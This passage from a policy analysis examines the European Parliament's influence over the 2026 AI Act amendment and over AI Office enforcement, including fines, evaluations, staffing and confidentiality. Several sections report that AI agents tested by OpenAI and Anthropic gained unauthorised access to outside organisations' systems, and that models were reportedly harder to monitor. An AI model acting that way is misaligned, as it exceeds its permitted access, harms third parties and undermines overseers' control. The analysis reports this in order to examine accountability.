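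| Public register of systems that companies consider exempt from the high-risk rules | No longer required | Keep it | Keep it, with less information | Mostly gained |
| Reporting to the Parliament | No new duty concerning the AI Office or codes | None in its changes to those articles | None | Did not try |

The Commission wanted to decide when companies had enough standards or guidance to comply with the high-risk rules. The rules would then have applied six months after that decision to systems such as recruitment software, and twelve months after it to AI in regulated products. Even without a decision, they would have applied by December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Members wanted fixed dates for predictability, according to SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026), an article from a society for technology lawyers.

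The Parliament thus took a politically sensitive decision away from the Commission. The drawback was that the final text uses the latest dates allowed under the Commission's proposal. Under that proposal, the rules on recruitment software could in theory have applied from late January 2027. This was never likely, because so few standards were ready, but the final text rules it out.

The Council did work on the AI Office that one might have expected from the Parliament. The Commission proposed to define the Office's enforcement powers, including fines, in an implementing act, which the Parliament could not have vetoed. Members of the Parliament left that paragraph unchanged, but the Council drafted articles that put the powers into the law, and the negotiators dropped the planned implementing act. As a result, the Parliament could vote on the powers.

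The new articles let the Office inspect a company's premises, copy its records and fine it, but they cover only the AI systems the Office supervises directly, not the models. Those systems now include AI built into the largest online platforms. The Office must publish its decisions on fines and binding commitments, including the company's name, so members will not have to ask for them.

If a national regulator suspects that one of these systems breaks the rules, it can ask the Office to act. The Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers and, if not, explain why. Members could have asked for something similar for their committees, such as a reasoned reply when IMCO or LIBE refers a case. They still could not have ordered an investigation, but the Office would have found it harder to give a vague answer.

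The Parliament proposed a new duty for the Office to promote innovation, competitiveness and fundamental rights, and to coordinate closely with data protection authorities. The negotiators deleted it. Removing the first part may have helped members, because a legal duty to promote competitiveness would have given the Office another reason to be lenient.

The Commission's proposal did not include the promise of adequate resources for the AI Office. However, the Commission's own staffing estimate is more useful for members than that promise. It estimated that the new tasks it proposed for the Office would need 53 full-time staff, of whom it could redeploy 15. Members can now ask in budget negotiations whether the Office has received the other 38.

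The Parliament achieved very little on codes of practice. Its only change to the paragraph on assessing the code for general-purpose models concerned which authorities the Commission should listen to, and it was dropped in the trilogue. Members did not ask for a say before the Commission judges a code. They also did not defend the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, though abolishing that power also removed their limited right to object.

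The amendment was also a missed chance to settle the dispute behind the March 2025 letter in the law itself. Legislators could have broadened the definition of systemic risk, but the final text leaves both the definition and Article 55 unchanged. Members had a reasonable excuse, since they had little time and may have feared that reopening the chapter on models would let others weaken it.

They did better with the public register. Some systems used in high-risk areas are exempt from the strict rules because they pose no significant risk, for example when they only do a narrow preparatory task. The company makes that judgment itself, and the Commission wanted to stop requiring it to register such systems. The Parliament and the Council insisted on registration. Amnesty and the other signatories welcomed this, but objected that companies would no longer have to publish the reason for the exemption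 or the countries where they sell the system, which are among the details a journalist or an MEP would most want to know.

### Fewer burdens or unreduced safeguards

Members agreed that the EU was implementing the Act badly but disagreed about what good implementation would involve. Kokalari wanted to remove "unnecessary bureaucracy and contradictory rules". McNamara wanted amendments that "genuinely simplify implementation without weakening the Act's core safeguards", and warned that urgency could not replace evidence.

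The best argument for reducing burdens is that a rule protects nobody if companies can't work out how to follow it. A small maker of recruitment software had no standards to use, so it might have spent its money on lawyers or left the market to a larger competitor. A manufacturer of industrial robots faced a different problem, because its product had to meet both the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules. If both sets of rules dealt with the same danger, a second set of documents would add costs without making the robot safer.

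Opponents of the changes could reply that the Act covers dangers that ordinary product law may miss, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. People need protection from these whether the AI is in a medical device or a chatbot. Postponing the rules also rewards governments and standards bodies for missing their deadlines, and penalises companies that prepared on time. If each sector gets its own version of the rules, a company that sells AI to several sectors may end up with more paperwork.

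This disagreement nearly stopped the amendment. The trilogue ended without a deal in late April, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. The centre-right in the Parliament, with German support, wanted products such as machinery and medical devices to follow their own sectoral laws instead of the AI Act. The centre-left and several governments refused. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI. But the Social Democrats in his own coalition wrote to their European colleagues that the change would leave gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones.

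The final compromise moved machinery from the AI Act to its own sectoral law, to which the Commission must add safety requirements for AI by August 2028. Medical devices and most other products stayed under the AI Act, but the Commission must identify where their sectoral laws already protect people equally well, and can then lift the Act's overlapping requirements.

The Commission must do both through delegated acts, so the Parliament can veto the details. This gives the Parliament more power over products, but not over general-purpose models. The organisations behind the open letter had criticised the Parliament for wanting thirteen delegated acts, which they thought would complicate the law. Members will need enough technical knowledge to notice when a draft removes a protection that the sectoral law does not replace.

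The missing standards were a good reason for a delay but a much weaker one for permanent changes, such as moving machinery out of most of the AI Act. Because the shortage of guidance was temporary, temporary relief could have been enough.

The Parliament's own version of the amendment had wider support among members than the later deal with the Council. On 18 March the two committees approved the Parliament's version by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*, and the full Parliament backed it by a similarly wide margin eight days later. In June, 423 members voted for the deal with the Council, 57 voted against and 174 abstained, according to a European Parliament press release. Many of those who abstained presumably disliked the compromise but did not want to block it, because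 the high-risk rules would then have applied in August with hardly anyone ready for them.

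## Parliamentary pressure on enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the enforcement powers that Lucilla Sioli described to IMCO in May. It sent its first formal requests for information within a month, and in early December it was reportedly preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. MEPs have called for tougher enforcement, new liability rules and international inspections. But they have no say in which companies the AI Office pursues, and the Office can tell them very little about a case while it is open.

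### The powers and the order of their use

The Commission will normally begin with the mildest step and go further if the provider's answers are unsatisfactory.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers, and fine a provider that refuses or misleads it | From late August |
| Evaluation | Test a model, itself or through independent experts, and demand access to it | None announced |
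| Request for measures | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it | None announced |
| Proceedings | Send preliminary findings, consider the provider's reply and impose a fine | Reportedly in preparation |

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The higher amount applies, so the maximum is €15 million only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

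The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, contains the practical rules. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and access to the servers it runs on. It can demand at least as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do, because the company might otherwise see which weaknesses they were looking for and fix only those.

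The steps don't have to come in this order. Before opening proceedings, the Commission can evaluate a model and, if it provisionally finds a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious harm, keep the model off the market. It cannot impose a fine as quickly, because the provider must have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the company before closing them. The implementing act gives members of the Parliament no similar right. A committee that thinks the Commission closed a case too early can therefore object only afterwards, and only if it knows about the case.

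### The first requests for information

Virkkunen announced the first use of these powers in an interview with Euractiv for its article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. The Commission had sent two sets of questions.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered the Commission's informal questions. Benifei had complained about the transparency of training data when the code was still a draft. Members can now judge this transparency for themselves, because the summaries must be public.

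The other set, on safety, went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. Whether a company received a request therefore does not show whether the Commission suspects it or is satisfied with it.

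Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that the Commission had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about their compliance, according to the news outlet MLex. Meta's inclusion is unsurprising because it had not signed the code, and the Commission had warned that companies outside the code might face more requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed over the summer that AI agents they were testing had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It is unclear whether these were the August requests or new ones, because Bloomberg later dated them to October.

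The Commission then asked both companies for more information. According to a report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

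### Does the Act cover tests before a model's release?

Both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened, and the Act may not cover such tests. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model is on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models still being used for research, development or prototyping. Constantin reports that lawyers have concluded that the Act does not cover these incidents.

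The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release or use. The mention of development would have little effect if events before release could not count. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run.

One way to reconcile the two articles is to separate the test from the risk assessment. The test itself may be exempt, but once the company puts the model on the EU market, it has to show that it assessed the risks properly, including the risk that the model breaks out of a test environment. The Commission could then penalise a bad assessment without claiming any power over the test. Bloomberg's sources similarly described the possible breach as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.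 The question about changes to risk assessments would help the Commission build such a case.

This argument does not work for a model a company never releases. Uuk's host, Jahangir, noted that scientific advisers were calling for stronger oversight of models developed for internal use. The Act's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control over models, people's ability to monitor them, and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

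The exemption also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. Breaking into another company's servers is acting in the real world, but neither company intended its agents to do this, so the exception may not apply. The Commission would have a stronger case if one of the models had already been on sale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If the company had released that model in the EU before the test, it could hardly rely on an exemption for work before release.

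The OpenAI incident happened in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could argue that it should not be fined for something it did before the Commission had that power. The Commission would have a better case over an inadequate risk assessment that the company left unchanged after 2 August.

Developers have to test dangerous capabilities before release, and they might do less of it if every test could lead to a fine. But the organisations whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to take part in research. Legislators could have clarified the exemption in the 2026 amendment if they had known about the problem. The Parliament voted on the final text on 16 June, about five weeks before OpenAI confirmed what had happened. Members now have to wait for another Commission proposal or a court ruling.

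### Staff and money

In June, Virkkunen told the Parliament that the AI Office's safety unit had more than 40 people. Stan reported in late July that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36. The figures may count different kinds of staff, but either way the EU has about 40 people for this work.

Forty people are probably enough to read the companies' answers, but it is much harder for them to test several companies' most advanced models, check whether the companies' own tests were sound, and write a decision that survives a challenge from highly paid lawyers. The Commission can hire independent experts for evaluations and appoint members of the scientific panel directly. But it has to check an expert's ties to the company, including contracts in at least the previous 12 months, and many people who know these models well have worked for the companies that make them.

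Virkkunen also told the Parliament in June that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", Agence Europe reported. Her statement addresses the Office's legal authority more than its capacity. A company can comply fully with a demand for access and still face little scrutiny if the Office has no staff available to examine the model.

Members had a chance to press for more staff when they voted on the EU's 2027 budget in the second half of November, a vote listed in European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). It is unclear whether the AI Office gained anything from the vote. The Commission allocates its own staff, so a larger total would not guarantee the AI Office more evaluators.

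### What members have asked for

Axel Voss, who had signed the March 2025 letter, criticised the Commission's enforcement in the autumn. According to Uuk, Voss thought enforcement was not keeping pace with AI and companies were not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models. Uuk's organisation campaigns for strict enforcement, so it has a reason to publicise such criticism, but Voss is not an obvious ally because he belongs to the centre-right EPP, which had sought to reduce the Act's burden on industry.

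Members disagreed widely in the plenary debate of 22 October, which was officially about the global governance of AI. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes broad support for talks with the United States and China. Voss proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory tests before AI systems reach the market. Sergey Lagodinsky wanted a "strategic AI restraint treaty". But Arba Kokalari, from the same group as Voss, accused Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" for demanding more rules while European developers fell behind. Lagodinsky replied by pointing to the agents that had escaped from their tests.

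A treaty would take years and need the agreement of governments that have so far rejected much milder rules. It would not help the AI Office decide what to do about OpenAI and Anthropic this winter. The proposals may even let members avoid the less attractive question of how the Office should use its 40 people.

#### Liability for damage

Benifei has focused on people and companies that AI harms. In October he argued that the Act's fines may punish a provider but do not compensate its victims. A victim still has to prove that the provider was at fault and that its fault caused the damage, which is especially difficult when an AI system made the harmful decision by itself.

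The AI liability directive, which the Commission withdrew, would have eased part of this burden by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a provider's fault had caused the harm. Before the October debate, members had asked for its revival. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, replied for the Commission that it had supported the directive but found "a big reluctance" in the Council. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

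The second law does not fit the summer's incidents very well. It covers software, but it compensates only people, not companies, and applies only to products on the market. An organisation hacked by an AI agent during a test would probably have to rely on ordinary national law and prove fault itself. Síkela is right about the Council, though. Even if the Parliament persuades the Commission to propose a directive again, governments can block it by refusing to negotiate.

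Kim van Sparrentak put the argument more simply, saying that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "dangerous junk" and expect the manufacturer to pay. The comparison helps show who should pay for the damage, but is less helpful on how to prove what caused it. An expert can usually examine a burnt charger, whereas the evidence of why an AI agent attacked a server may exist only in its developer's records.

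Liability rules would let a victim sue without waiting for the AI Office to act, which is an advantage over the AI Act for anyone who distrusts the Commission. But they would work slowly, and only after someone had suffered damage.

#### The November open letter

In November two members, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, signed an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI safety and policy. According to Uuk's newsletter, the signatories wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests with every further step needed, from evaluations to fines and the withdrawal of models. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers report, such as the computing power they used or the results of their own tests. Finally, they wanted the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada had proposed.

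The demand for verification is the most practical of these. Much of the code relies on companies' own accounts of what they do, and a request for information only produces more of them. An evaluation would let the Office compare those accounts with the model's behaviour. The letter is weakened by being addressed to the European Council, where heads of state and government meet. These leaders can influence the Commission's priorities and funding, but they do not decide AI Act cases. The letter also shows less support in the Parliament than the one about Mythos in May, since only two of the 720 members signed it, compared with 30 for the earlier letter.

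### The resolution of 12 November

The Parliament's main formal statement of the autumn was a resolution from the Constitutional Affairs Committee on the institutional aspects of AI in European integration. It deals mainly with AI in elections, public administration and EU institutions. Members adopted it by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026).

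Members called for systematic parliamentary assessments of AI's risks and opportunities, reform of European electoral law, and new rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including protection of a person's likeness. They insisted that AI should not replace human political responsibility. They also asked for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, an idea the committee had backed before the October debate.

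The most relevant proposal for the AI Act is a "European Parliament AI observatory", an administrative unit that would help committees evaluate AI laws already in force and study how AI affects the balance between the EU institutions. It could benefit the working group on the Act, which has almost no research staff of its own. An observatory could, for instance, track which companies have published training summaries or compare the safety reports that signatories make public.

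Members want the observatory to be "budget-neutral", so its staff would have to come from elsewhere in the Parliament. It would not give members any new right to the Commission's documents. According to published accounts, the resolution concerns scrutiny of AI in general, not the AI Office's handling of particular companies. The Commission has until mid-February 2027 to respond, but members do not need its help to create the observatory because it would be part of the Parliament's own administration.

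### The Commission's public answers

The Commission has not disputed that the risks are serious. Speaking in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the AI Office had started to enforce the rules. She has repeatedly said that the existing Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. If so, the Commission has no excuse for not acting on the summer's incidents. Some lawyers doubt that the Act is enough, and if they are right, the first provider to challenge a decision in court could expose a gap in it.

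The Parliament seems to deserve little credit for the enforcement so far. The first requests went out in August, before the criticism from Voss and the October debate, and the incidents gave the Commission an obvious reason to act. The later questions came after members had complained, but also after the Office had found the companies' first answers inadequate. At most, members have made it more embarrassing for the Commission to stop there.

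### What members can learn about open cases

The Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains from providers. Its implementing act applies this duty to every document in a proceeding. The Commission can decide that an overriding interest justifies publication, but it must first give the company a week to object. The company under investigation cannot see the file until it has received preliminary findings. The scientists on the Act's panel must sign a confidentiality declaration before they start work.

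A member who asks Virkkunen what OpenAI told the AI Office will therefore probably not get an answer. Members might learn more from an informal closed-door briefing, but they could not repeat it in a debate or use it in a resolution. A request for documents may not help either, since the Commission refused to reconsider its secrecy over X's compliance report.

Some of this secrecy protects the investigation. Companies will be more open about their failures if competitors cannot read their answers. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and a premature announcement could damage a company that turns out to have complied.

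There is also a good case for keeping politicians away from individual decisions. Members who want to punish OpenAI might use access to its file, but so might members who want to spare a European company such as Mistral or avoid a trade dispute with Washington. If a committee had seen the evidence and publicly demanded a fine, the company could argue in the EU courts that the Commission had given in to political pressure. The Commission has to act impartially, and losing its first big case for failing to do so would weaken every later one.

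This argument would be more convincing if the Commission were an independent regulator. Confidentiality keeps members of the Parliament out of a case, but the Commission's own political interests, such as its interests in trade talks with the US government, can still influence it.

Members could still ask for information that does not identify a company or reveal its secrets. On 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, on its enforcement activities. It could also give the IMCO and LIBE committees regular figures on how many requests it has sent, how many answers arrived late, how many models it has evaluated and how many cases it has closed without a fine. The last figure would be especially valuable because members are least likely to hear about those cases.
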